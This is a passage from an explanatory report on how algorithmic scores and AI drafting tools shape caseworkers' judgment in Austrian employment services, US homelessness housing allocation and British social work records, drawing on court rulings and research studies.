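Austria's employment service, the AMS, began developing its model in 2016 and planned to make counselors use it from January 2021. Its official name was the Labor Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS), but most people called it the AMS algorithm. Unlike the Polish questionnaire, it made a statistical prediction, using regression to estimate how likely a jobseeker was to be employed for a certain number of days within a given future period.

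Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), lists the inputs as age group, sex, country group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupation, previous career, the regional labor market and how long the person had been registered. The estimate placed people in a high, medium or low group. The medium group was to get the most support. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in the low group could still use 90 to 95 percent of the support measures, but not expensive specialized training.

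The use of sex and care duties raises an obvious objection. If employers have been reluctant to hire mothers, a model fitted to past employment will tend to give mothers lower estimates, and the agency may then treat the effect of discrimination as a fact about the jobseeker. But a lower estimate did not always mean less help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the medium group runs from 30 to 70 percent and that being a woman with care duties lowers the estimate by 5 points:

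| | Man without care duties | Woman with care duties, otherwise identical | Consequence for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the upper line | 72%, high group | 67%, medium group | More support |
| Near the lower line | 32%, medium group | 27%, low group | No expensive specialized training |

A counselor who wanted to protect women from the model's effects would have to override it in the second case but not in the first.

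The rules let counselors correct the group a jobseeker was assigned to, and the software could not later overwrite the correction. Counselors could also read an explanation of the classification and ask a specialist in their office to check whether it was plausible. They were trained to consider facts the model lacked, such as motivation, debts, housing and detailed qualifications. The model recorded education on only a three-point scale. If a jobseeker disagreed with the counselor's assessment, the counselor had to record the disagreement.

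The AMS also monitored how often counselors made changes, so that it could step in if they were routinely accepting the model's result. This monitoring would have given Austrian counselors a reason to make changes, whereas the on-screen warning in Poland made counselors wary of changing too many profiles.

### Five years in the Austrian courts

In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued that only internal guidelines gave counselors the final say, and that with shorter consultations they might routinely adopt the computed value. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It held that European data protection law restricts only decisions made without any human involvement, and that how counselors might misuse the tool was a separate matter.

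The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside in December 2023, two weeks after the *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores. It agreed that existing law let the AMS process personal data to estimate people's job chances. But under *SCHUFA*, calculating the estimate could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined which group a person was placed in, even if a counselor made the formal decision. Training and guidelines might show that counselors did not rely on the model alone, but could not rule out that the estimate was decisive. The lower court had to establish what else counselors considered and how much weight they gave it.

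On September 1, 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again sided with the AMS. It found that counselors played a substantive part, because they interviewed each jobseeker first and could, and sometimes had to, depart from the computed value. According to PPC Land, the court saw "no indications" that counselors would treat the value as decisive despite the guidelines and controls.

The court's reasoning is sensible, but it relies heavily on instructions and safeguards. Polish counselors were also allowed to change a profile but hardly ever did. Austria's rules were better, so its counselors might well have made more corrections. The AMS had tested the system in a pilot from late 2018. The most useful evidence would have been how often counselors in that pilot corrected a jobseeker's group, and whether they did so when facts missing from the system gave them reason to.

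Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one. It also describes the decision as supporting the tool's continued use, but the tool no longer existed by then. In VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, AMS head Johannes Kopf said the ban had forced the AMS in the fall of 2020 to delete nearly all of the system, which was worth about €2.5 million. He said the AMS would not revive it and that today one would probably use AI instead.

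### Why Allegheny's staff override more often

Allegheny's override rates of 18 to 39 percent are higher than the Polish rates partly because they cover only the highest-risk cases, while the Polish rates cover all profiled jobseekers. If every change in Poland had concerned someone in profile III, the rate within that group would still have been below 2 percent by the ministry's count. By the later estimate, it could have been as high as about 12 percent, which is much closer to Allegheny's.

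Stricter rules can't explain the rest, because Allegheny requires a supervisor's approval as well as a written reason. The more important difference is probably that Polish counselors, unlike Allegheny's screeners, could choose most of the answers, so they could settle a disagreement before the software produced a profile.

Workload matters too. Douglas County's screening teams spent about three times as long on each referral as most Polish interviews lasted in 2015. Overriding a high score in Allegheny also saves an investigator a visit, but overriding a Polish profile created no extra training places.

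The biggest difference is in the stakes. An Allegheny supervisor knows that a mistake in either direction could badly hurt a child, and so has reason to closely check a score that doesn't fit the call. A Polish jobseeker wrongly placed in profile III lost the chance to apply for training but might not know it, so the counselor was unlikely to hear about the mistake.

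## Who decides which homeless people are housed first, the score or the caseworker?

American homelessness agencies largely rely on a score to decide what kind of housing to consider a person for, but caseworkers influence the answers behind the score and what happens when a place opens. Petry, Hill and colleagues (2021) examined 16 communities and found that staff appeared to follow the scoring guidelines when matching people to housing. Unlike a high AFST score, which may lead to a child welfare investigation, a high housing score improves a person's chance of getting a home, so applicants and the workers who want to help them have a reason to raise it.

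### Seventeen points in seven minutes

Coordinated entry is the shared process that a community's homelessness agencies use to assess people and refer them to housing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of the Continuum of Care* (2017) requires every Continuum of Care, the local body that plans homelessness services, to run such a system. Agencies can then compare everyone in the community who needs housing, instead of each choosing only among the people who come to it for help.

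The scarcest help is usually permanent supportive housing, which combines a long-term home with services for people with disabilities. Rapid rehousing offers temporary help with rent. Transitional housing lasts up to 24 months, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

The most common assessment has been the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). The consulting firm OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions created it. Their *Vulnerability Index* (2015), the second version for single adults, has 27 numbered questions, usually takes less than seven minutes and requires no training. All answers are self-reported.

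Suppose a 52-year-old man lost his apartment after a breakup and now sleeps in his car. The interviewer would score his answers like this:

| What he says | Points |
|---|---|
| He usually sleeps in his car | 1 |
| He has been homeless for 14 months | 1 |
| He owes someone money | 1 |
| He has no planned activities that make him happy | 1 |
| The breakup helped cause his homelessness | 1 |
| He has a chronic heart problem | 1 |
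| He is not taking a medicine his doctor prescribed | 1 |
| He went to an emergency room once and talked to the police once in six months (a point requires four such contacts) | 0 |
| Neither drinking nor mental health has cost him housing or would make it hard to keep | 0 |
| His other answers | 0 |
| **Total, out of 17** | **7** |

People who score 0 to 3 get no housing help, those who score 4 to 7 are assessed for rapid rehousing, and those who score 8 or more are assessed for permanent supportive housing. This man scores 7. If he says that drinking once got him evicted, he scores 8. If he adds that he also lost an apartment because of depression, he gains two more points, one for mental health and one for having physical, mental and substance problems together.

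The developers meant the VI-SPDAT to be a quick first sort. A trained worker would then do the full SPDAT assessment, interpreting the person's answers and checking them against other evidence. But Community Solutions and OrgCode's *VI-SPDAT Manual* (2014) also allowed communities to refer people to housing based on the VI-SPDAT alone, though it acknowledged that this was less precise.

### Where the worker comes in

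The manual fixed the order of the questions and most of their wording. It also barred staff from filling in the form from observation or their own files, so a worker who remembered a client's drinking from an earlier shelter stay could not use that memory to add a point to the client's score.

A worker could, however, explain a question. The man might say that his landlord evicted him over unpaid rent, not drinking. If the worker asks where the rent money went, he may change his answer. The worker's question could be fair clarification or coaching, and the completed form would look the same either way. Karusala and colleagues (2019) interviewed policymakers and caseworkers and found that answers also depended on the person's mood, how much they trusted the worker and how well the worker prompted them.

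A worker who thinks a score is too low can ask for the full assessment. Many communities also hold case conferences, meetings where agencies discuss people on the list and match them with openings. A worker can argue there that someone with 7 points is in more danger than someone with 9. These meetings can bring in facts the form misses, but they may also favor people whose caseworkers argue well.

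Caseworkers can affect who gets housed even when the order of the list is fixed. In Allegheny County, staff remove people they can't reach for 45 days from the waiting list, unless those people are in a shelter or an outreach program. So a worker who keeps looking for a client may help that person more than a higher score would.

The developers expected some false answers. In the manual's sample script, the interviewer warns that some people say what they think the interviewer wants to hear, and promises that honesty will bring better support. That promise is doubtful for someone with 7 points. Workers have a motive to help people score higher, much like the caseworkers who raised a foster child's CANS score to protect a placement. It is unclear how often workers inflate or coach answers, and the records would rarely show it.

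Inflating a client's score also hurts other applicants, because it doesn't add apartments. If one worker coaches a client from 7 to 8, the client may take a place from someone whose worker read the questions as written. People who value their privacy lose out too, since refusing to discuss drug use earns no point.

### Lower scores for Black clients

The VI-SPDAT had problems even when everyone answered honestly. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, cite Brown and colleagues (2018) as showing that it was poorly validated. Allegheny County's own 2018 analysis found that scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. Former clients there also complained that the interview took 45 minutes, far longer than the form promised, and risked reviving old traumas.

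Between January 2018 and the summer of 2020, Black single adults in Allegheny averaged 7.5 points and White single adults 8.4. The standard form's cutoff for permanent supportive housing falls between those averages. Housing programs enrolled 14.5 percent of the Black clients and 17.6 percent of the White clients. Black and White clients with the same score were about equally likely to enroll, which suggests that the gap came largely from the scores and not from how staff used them.

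Hennepin County's *Dropping racially biased tool create more equitable access to services* reports the same pattern in and around Minneapolis, where people of color received lower scores and fewer referrals. A difference in scores doesn't prove bias, since White clients in Allegheny were somewhat more likely to have a disability or to be chronically homeless. But when researchers applied Allegheny's later model to the same period, it rated Black clients slightly higher-risk than White clients.

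By December 2020, the VI-SPDAT's maintainers had announced that they would phase it out. Hennepin dropped it and Allegheny built a replacement, but other places kept using it. Santa Clara County, California, had an "interim" version dated October 2022, and in November 2024 San Bernardino County posted a copy of the third version, OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index* (2020). One likely reason is that communities must use some assessment, and this one was free and familiar.

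### A score from county records

In August 2020, Allegheny replaced the questionnaire with the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), which draws on the same Data Warehouse as the AFST. Three models estimate how likely it is that, within 12 months, a person will spend time in jail, have a Medicaid-funded hospital stay for behavioral health, or make at least four Medicaid-funded emergency room visits. The tool combines the three results into a score from 1 to 10.

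Staff can't edit that score, but they can add a second one from Alt-AHA, a short survey made from the VI-SPDAT questions that best predicted the same events. Staff must use the survey if the county's records on a person are missing or less than 90 days old, if the person recently moved to the county or has not lived there consistently, or if the person is fleeing domestic violence and so may not have used services. They sometimes use it in other cases, and must always record why. The higher of the two scores counts.

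An override can therefore only help the applicant. The rule makes sense when the records contain little information, but it also gives some people a second chance at a high score. If both scores were random whole numbers from 1 to 10, a single score would average 5.5, while the higher of two would average about 7.2. Among clients who had both scores, the two were almost unrelated.

Cheng and Chouldechova, who had earlier compared senior and junior AFST screeners, studied the change with Cameron Drayton and Vaithianathan. The team had ties to the tool and the county. Vaithianathan led the AHA's development, Chouldechova gave feedback on its methods, and Drayton had interned at the county's human services department. The county could comment on the paper but not block it.

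They analyzed 6,542 assessments of single adults from January 2018 to March 2022. Before the switch, a person's AHA score, calculated afterward, had almost no relationship to whether a program enrolled them. After it, each extra point raised the odds of enrollment by about 35 percent among people without the survey. The list had clearly changed, but the racial gap had not:

| Share enrolled in a housing program | Black clients | White clients |
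|---|---|---|
| Under the VI-SPDAT | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Under the AHA, everyone | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Under the AHA, clients who took the survey | 15.4% | 30.0% |

The figures imply that among clients who did not take the survey, programs enrolled about 20 percent of Black clients and 21 percent of White clients. Most of the remaining gap therefore came from the survey, which staff gave to 24.5 percent of White clients and 11.8 percent of Black clients.

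That does not mean staff favored White clients. The county had poorer records on them, so the rules required the survey for more of them. But staff also often recorded low use of services as the reason for surveying White clients, which looks more like discretion, since the rules list that reason only for people fleeing violence. Among surveyed clients, the racial difference was no longer statistically significant after Cheng and colleagues adjusted for eligibility and other factors. But its estimated size barely shrank, and with only 399 surveys, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

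The researchers also could not rule out effects of the pandemic, which changed housing policy during the same months. They measured enrollment in a program, which does not guarantee that the person moved into a home.

Missing records can lower a family's AFST score, but in housing they would push an applicant down the list. The survey lets housing applicants fill in what the records miss, an opportunity Allegheny does not give families reported to its hotline.

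### Helping the neediest or helping the most

Before federal policy pushed communities toward vulnerability scores, caseworkers in St. Louis relied largely on their own judgment to place people. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) studied those choices in *Discretionary Trees*, using records of about 12,500 households from 2007 to 2014.

The researchers first trained a short decision tree to predict each placement from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about facts such as income and age. They treated its predictions as the caseworkers' usual rules and any other placement, about a quarter of the total, as discretion. They focused on 688 households that received transitional housing when the tree predicted an emergency shelter, and 749 that received a shelter when it predicted transitional housing.

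For each household, they estimated the benefit of transitional housing as:

benefit = chance of returning to homelessness after a shelter − chance of returning after transitional housing

In a hypothetical example, a very vulnerable household might have an 80 percent chance of returning to homelessness after a shelter stay and a 75 percent chance after transitional housing, a benefit of 5 percentage points. For a less vulnerable household, transitional housing might lower the risk from 50 to 30 percent, a benefit of 20 points. A list ranked by vulnerability puts the first household ahead, although the second would benefit more.

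Caseworkers seem to have noticed such differences. The households they moved up to transitional housing were less vulnerable than others the tree predicted would go to a shelter, but they had more to gain from the move. The households they moved down were also less vulnerable than usual, and lost no more than a typical household would have.

This is encouraging evidence for discretion, but its strength depends on what counts as discretion. A more complex model predicted the same placements much better than the four-question tree, with an area under the curve of about 0.94 for transitional housing versus 0.87. Some apparent exceptions may therefore have followed rules that were too complicated for the tree to capture, such as a program's admission criteria. The benefits are also estimates, since no household received both kinds of help. Even if caseworkers did choose the households that would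 gain most, passing over the neediest is a moral choice that a community might not want them to make privately.

In a follow-up, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat overrides as a limited budget. Suppose a caseworker can make one exception in the next two weeks. The best policy is to use it this week only if the gain exceeds the average gain expected next week. The distribution of gains then matters as much as the average:

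| Possible gain from an exception each week | Average | Best choice in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 half the time, 10 half the time | 5 | Use it on any gain of 10 |
| 0 half the time, 4 in 45% of weeks, 64 in 5% | 5 | Pass up a 4 and wait for a possible 64 |

Doubling every gain would also double the average, so the best choices would stay the same. The paper proves this result more generally, for many weeks and many exceptions. It implies that caseworkers should save their exceptions when a few cases matter far more than the rest, and use them sooner when most cases matter about equally.

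The St. Louis records fit the idea of a budget only loosely. Caseworkers were less likely to move a household down to a shelter when more people had recently left transitional housing, with the odds falling by 19 percent for every 4.4 extra departures in a week. The researchers interpret this as exceptions becoming easier to make when places open up. A simpler explanation is that caseworkers filled empty beds, which the decision tree did not take into account. The odds of an exception were also 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, but the researchers accept that weekend staffing could explain that.

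### Could a language model rank people?

In *Street-Level AI* (2025), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues tested whether language models would set the same priorities as the scores or the caseworkers. In one experiment, eight models chose which of two households should get transitional housing, using ten pairs that 458 members of the public had judged in an earlier study. The models, like the public, favored the more vulnerable household in some pairs and the less vulnerable one in others. When the models were given only predictions of who would return to homelessness, all but GPT-3.5 consistently favored the household with the lower risk, the opposite of a policy that puts the most vulnerable first.

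The second experiment used real questionnaires from 1,584 St. Louis households assessed between 2021 and 2024. To keep the data private, the researchers ran two small models on their own computers. Each model compared many pairs of households, and the researchers combined its choices into a ranking. They then repeated the whole process.

Neither model's two rankings matched well. Their correlation was between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The rankings' correlations with VI-SPDAT scores ranged from about −0.20 to 0.22.

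The researchers also checked which rankings best predicted who received intensive housing help. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT had an area under the curve of 0.69, compared with about 0.62 for the better language model. For families and young people, every ranking was close to chance. St. Louis staff were therefore not simply working down a list of scores, although apartment vacancies may explain this as much as anyone's judgment does.

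The inconsistency is a good reason not to use those two models, but both are far weaker than the models available in late 2026. Disagreement with the VI-SPDAT is also a poor test of a model, because the VI-SPDAT itself has a poor record. The researchers mentioned both need and available resources in their instructions but didn't specify whether to favor the neediest household or the one that would benefit most. A better model could apply either rule more consistently, but a community would still have to choose which rule to use.

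### The federal rules in late 2026

Communities now have more freedom to choose whether the score or the caseworker decides who is housed first. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ended its guidance on the order in which communities should fill permanent supportive housing in *Withdrawal of Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness* (2025). In guidance issued on June 16, HUD (2026) tells communities to set priorities that fit local needs and comply with civil rights law. If the next household on the list is not ready to accept a place, communities may offer it to the household after that.

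Permanent supportive housing is still limited to households in which someone has a disability. HUD's 2017 notice on coordinated entry also bars communities from using a protected characteristic, including a specific diagnosis or disability, to set priorities, according to the NC Balance of State Continuum of Care's *Coordinated Assessment Exchange* (2017). The VI-SPDAT does not fit this rule well, because a person can earn a point by expressing interest in a program for people with HIV or AIDS.

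HUD has also tried to change which kinds of housing it funds. Its 2026 funding notice reserved $1.3 billion for new transitional housing and service projects, but on August 7 a federal judge ruled the reservation unlawful and ordered HUD to rescind the notice, according to the National Association of Counties article *HUD releases funding opportunity for Continuum of Care Program*. A shift toward transitional housing would leave less money for the permanent homes at the top of most lists, which would affect what caseworkers can offer.

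## What becomes of caseworkers' judgment when AI drafts the case record?

Caseworkers who let AI draft their records exercise their judgment mainly by editing. The software gives them a fluent account of a visit that they must correct and sign, rather than a score they can override. British social workers say these tools save time, but also that false statements are reaching official files. It is unclear how many errors they miss, or whether they understand a family less well when they write less about it.

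### From a recorded visit to a signed note

Suppose that the hungry seven-year-old lives in England, and a social worker visits the mother with a transcription tool running on a phone. The record then takes shape in four steps:

1. The tool records the conversation.
2. Speech recognition software turns the recording into text.
3. A language model, similar to those behind ChatGPT, condenses the text into a case note or drafts an assessment.
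4. The social worker reads the draft, corrects it and copies it into the council's case system.

An AI draft can introduce a judgment that nobody in the room made. For example, a mother might say, "Some nights I'm too tired to cook," and the draft might say that she "struggles to meet the child's basic needs," which is a conclusion about neglect. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026), a government-funded briefing based on discussions with councils and suppliers, reports concern that the lines between what a person said, what the AI inferred and what the practitioner concluded are becoming blurred.

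A screener knows that an algorithm produced the risk score. A drafted case note mixes AI-generated assessments with facts, and any assessment the social worker leaves unchanged goes on record as their own professional view. Councils also can't calculate an equivalent of the override rate unless they keep the original drafts and compare them with the signed versions.

The best-known tool in British social work is Magic Notes, made by Beam. Councils also use Microsoft Copilot, and the British government has developed its own tool, Minute (Parker, 2025, *Transcribing trust*). In 2025, 85 local authorities were using a single transcription tool (Parker, 2026, *Scribe and prejudice*). Dumfries and Galloway, a rural Scottish council, trained 1,100 staff to use Magic Notes, but only about 300 were using it regularly some nine months after the council adopted it across its social work service. In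 the United States, some of the federally funded pilots chosen in August 2026 also aim to cut child welfare paperwork.

### What social workers catch

The main British study comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body funded by the Nuffield Foundation. The institute conducted 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025, covering 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organization for adult social care. Most interviewees were social workers who had used the AI tools. The others included outside experts and managers who had bought or evaluated the tools.

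Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the findings in a webinar, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. Social workers had found several kinds of error in their drafts:

- **Invented facts.** One draft said that a person had shown signs of suicidal thinking, which had not come up in the conversation.
- **Wrong or garbled names.**
- **Irrelevant detail.** A draft could dwell on the weather or a pet and obscure the parents' fights, which were distressing the child.
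- **Unsuitable language.** One social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

The social worker caught the invented suicidal thoughts before they entered the official record, but other errors got through. In Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an interviewee says wrong names and someone's talk about a cat ended up on children's files because a colleague had not proofread properly.

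Some social workers spent about two minutes checking the draft for glaring errors before pasting it into the system, while others checked it line by line and saved no time. The largest time savings may therefore come partly from the people who check least, though the study did not measure this.

None of the interviewees thought errors remained in their own records, but some had seen errors in colleagues' work. One would expect this if people are unaware of the mistakes they miss. Thirty-nine interviews are too few to estimate how common such mistakes are.

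A council could measure how well staff check AI drafts by giving them practice drafts with planted errors, along with the recordings, and counting how many errors they correct. Allegheny's software fault accidentally created a similar test when it showed wrong scores to screeners who could still check the original records.

### When the draft leaves something out

A missing fact is harder to catch than an invented one, because nothing on the page looks wrong. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) found that one of four models left out or softened women's health problems more often than men's. Rickman took social workers' descriptions of the care needs of 617 older people in one London borough and used a language model to make a second version of each, identical except for the person's gender. The four models then summarized both versions at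 six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

Because each pair described the same needs, any consistent difference between the summaries for men and women came from the model. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Google's Gemma used about 5 percent more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8 percent more about mental health. Some individual words differed much more:

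| Word in Gemma's summaries | Uses for men | Uses for women |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 18 | 1 |
| Complex | 167 | 105 |
| Unable | 373 | 276 |
| Text (as in "the text describes") | 2,726 | 5,042 |

In one pair of summaries, Gemma wrote that an 84-year-old man living alone had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility." Given the same facts about a woman, it wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." A manager deciding whose care to arrange first could easily put the man ahead.

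Rickman also checked whether the models had invented diagnoses. He searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a summary contained a term that was missing from the original. The gender gap in Gemma's summaries therefore came mostly from leaving information out. A social worker who checks every sentence of the woman's summary against the file might find each one defensible and still sign a misleading account. The bias is obvious when her summary is compared with the man's version, but the social worker would not see that version.

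The effect on any single record is usually small. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, so the gap in "unable" is fewer than 3 extra uses per 100 summaries. Rickman did not test whether the wording changed anyone's care. He also used small models from 2024 and texts of no more than 500 words, so the results are weak evidence of how today's much stronger models would handle an hour-long conversation.

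The contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 is more likely to remain relevant, because it means the choice of model can matter. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a later paper discussing the experiment, calls model selection a clinical decision in itself. But social workers don't usually make that decision, and Parker notes that councils have no detailed information on how the tools compare for bias or accuracy.

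### The Victorian court report

The clearest published case of an AI-drafted error in child protection comes from Victoria, Australia. In September 2024, the state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, reported that a child protection worker had used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The case involved a young child whose parents had been charged in relation to sexual offenses.

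Child protection staff had been told that the father used the child's doll for sexual purposes. The report to the court instead described the doll as a sign that the parents were supporting the child's development with "age-appropriate toys." The commissioner found that the report downplayed the risk to the child, although the errors did not change the agency's or the court's decisions. The worker had also entered sensitive personal information into ChatGPT, and the commissioner ordered the department to block staff from using it and similar tools.

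The draft got the significance of the doll wrong. The family did own one, so a proofreader checking that fact would have found no mistake. To notice the error, the worker had to keep the whole case in mind while reading a reassuring sentence, which is much harder than correcting a misspelled name.

In this case, the worker used a general chatbot without proper controls, rather than a transcription tool bought by the agency. One case can't show how often such errors happen, but this one may not have been isolated. When the department reviewed a year of cases handled by the worker's unit, it found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them.

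### How an error travels

A court may rely on a case record years after a visit, when the social worker no longer remembers the visit and the council may have deleted the recording. Bruff asked how much weight a judge should give an AI-drafted record compared with one a person wrote, and who is accountable if a false statement leads to a wrong decision. Adults who grew up in care also read their files to understand what happened to them, and a false account of their mother could mislead them.

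Errors can also affect risk assessments. If a drafted note contained a false statement that the seven-year-old's mother had talked about suicide, the next worker might record a mental health problem on a form like Minnesota's. The one point this adds could move the family from moderate to high risk.

A predictive risk model like the AFST is less exposed to drafting errors because it uses coded records, such as jail stays and earlier referrals, rather than case notes. But staff create some of those codes after reading the notes. If a false statement in a note leads an investigator to record a finding of neglect, the model will count that finding, and developers may later use it to train a new model. No one looking at the data could tell that the finding began with a drafting error.

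Human records are unreliable too. When researchers compared Washington State workers' risk forms with the same workers' notes, the two often did not match. Parker accepts that a tool used responsibly might produce records as good as a stretched social worker's own notes, or better. A fair evaluation would compare both kinds of record with a recording of the visit. If the unaided notes contained more errors, the case for the tools would be strong, even though the tools' errors are sometimes alarming.

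### Who gets the time?

Social workers have good reason to want help with paperwork. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that social workers spend at least 68 percent of their time on text, including notes, emails and data entry. Interviewees told the Ada Lovelace Institute that AI tools had let them stop working at night and on weekends. Some said they listened better when they weren't taking notes.

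The published figures on time saved come mostly from organizations with a stake in the result:

- **Dumfries and Galloway.** Stephen Morgan, who runs the council's social work services, told the CELCIS webinar that staff in a pilot saved up to nine hours a week. The figure comes from the council's own data and staff reports.
- **System C.** This software company reports a 68 percent gain in the documentation stage and 40 percent across the whole assessment, in System C's *Councils report up to 40% more assessment capacity without adding headcount*. It used trial data from its own customers.
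- **Magic Notes.** The technology trade association techUK (2025) cites an "independent study" in which one council could save £23.30 for every £1 spent. It doesn't name the study or who paid for it, and the figure is a five-year projection.

Britain's Department of Health and Social Care cites a pilot in Swindon's adult social care service in *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), but does not say who funded or evaluated it. Administrative time fell by 63 percent, and the average time to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5. The average assessment conversation also fell from 90 minutes to 30.

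The department presents the shorter conversation as a benefit, but this is hard to reconcile with the promise of more time for people. Morgan said note-taking could take up 30 to 40 percent of some complex meetings. Cutting that much from a 90-minute conversation would leave 54 to 63 minutes, not 30. Swindon's staff may have found other ways to avoid wasting time, or they may be asking people less.

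Whether families benefit also depends on what managers do with the hours saved. Morgan said that his council did not adopt the tool to cut costs and would not use it to give staff more cases. Elsewhere, one manager wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Solihull set a £50,000 savings target for Magic Notes (CIPFA, *Solihull Metropolitan Borough Council*). *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the council was considering an AI tool that could help replace more than 20 social care jobs it was cutting.

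A second daily visit might help a family that would otherwise have waited, but it would also give the social worker another draft to check and less time to check each one. Poland's employment counselors, who had about five minutes per interview, almost never corrected a jobseeker's profile.

### Does writing do some of the thinking?

Some social workers argue that writing case records is more than administration. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Christian policy charity CARE, Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers (BASW) describes writing as a way of making sense of what has happened. A social worker writing about a seven-year-old might have to decide whether the mother's tiredness matters more than the empty fridge, and may realize while writing that nobody asked who looks after the child in the evenings. Someone editing an AI draft can skip that work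 because the draft already has an order and an emphasis.

Participants in Lacey's discussions worried most about students and newly qualified staff, who might start using the tools before they had learned to record and analyze a case themselves. The participants also thought that withholding AI could drive staff to use it without supervision.

Defenders of AI drafting answer that much of the writing takes little thought. Morgan compares the tool to a Dictaphone and a typist, which social workers used for years without anyone saying they had stopped thinking. A draft can also prompt thought. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave a drafting tool to four social workers in South Korea for two weeks. The social workers reported that it brought up information they had missed during interviews.

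AI transcription is comparable to a typist's work because the social worker has already decided what matters before dictating. The comparison fails for summaries, since a language model that summarizes a visit selects what to record before the social worker does. Some British social workers dictate their own notes to the tools on the way to their next appointment, which seems to remove most of the typing but still requires them to do most of the thinking.

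Councils could build on that habit by letting the tool draft the account of who said what, but requiring the social worker to write or dictate the analysis before seeing any AI draft of it. No study cited here has tested whether social workers make better decisions when they write the analysis first than when they edit the tool's draft.

### Who is responsible for the draft?

BASW's 2025 practice guidance holds social workers accountable for their AI-assisted work, and those who use AI on a personal device without their employer's permission face greater liability. It also urges employers to provide training and clear rules, according to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*. On November 20, 2026, the government published its first AI guidance for both children's and adults' social care in England, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence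 (AI) in social care* (2026). This non-statutory guidance sets out principles on governance, data protection and professional oversight. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, said at its launch that organizations must take responsibility for governing the tools and supporting their use.

These positions are compatible if each party is held responsible for what it can control. A social worker can fairly be blamed for signing a note that names the wrong child. But only the council or the supplier can test thousands of summaries for gender bias, and only the council can make sure staff have time to check their drafts.

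Rules on when staff may use the tools still vary. Some local authorities have banned them for statutory work, and some police forces don't allow them in joint meetings with social workers and children. In *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice*, from the profession's regulator, Social Work England, participants debated whether prescriptive guidance would conflict with holding social workers accountable for their own decisions.

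The public seems to care a great deal about whether a social worker checks what AI writes. Meers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,127 carers in England to read one of three versions of a care assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, a tool like Magic Notes wrote a summary and the social worker checked it. The third also had an AI summary, but with no mention of a check. Carers rated the unchecked version far worse on almost every measure. They rated the checked version higher than handwritten notes for transparency and for giving enough information for a fair decision, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case.

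The carers read that a social worker had checked the summary, but not how long the check took. Participants in Lacey's discussions asked for a clearer definition of meaningful review, and the Ada Lovelace Institute wants decision-makers to be able to identify records that AI helped write more easily. A council could address both concerns by labeling each AI-drafted record and keeping the draft and the recording long enough to audit a sample. Keeping recordings of families' private conversations is risky, so the council would need to limit who can hear them and delete them on a fixed date.
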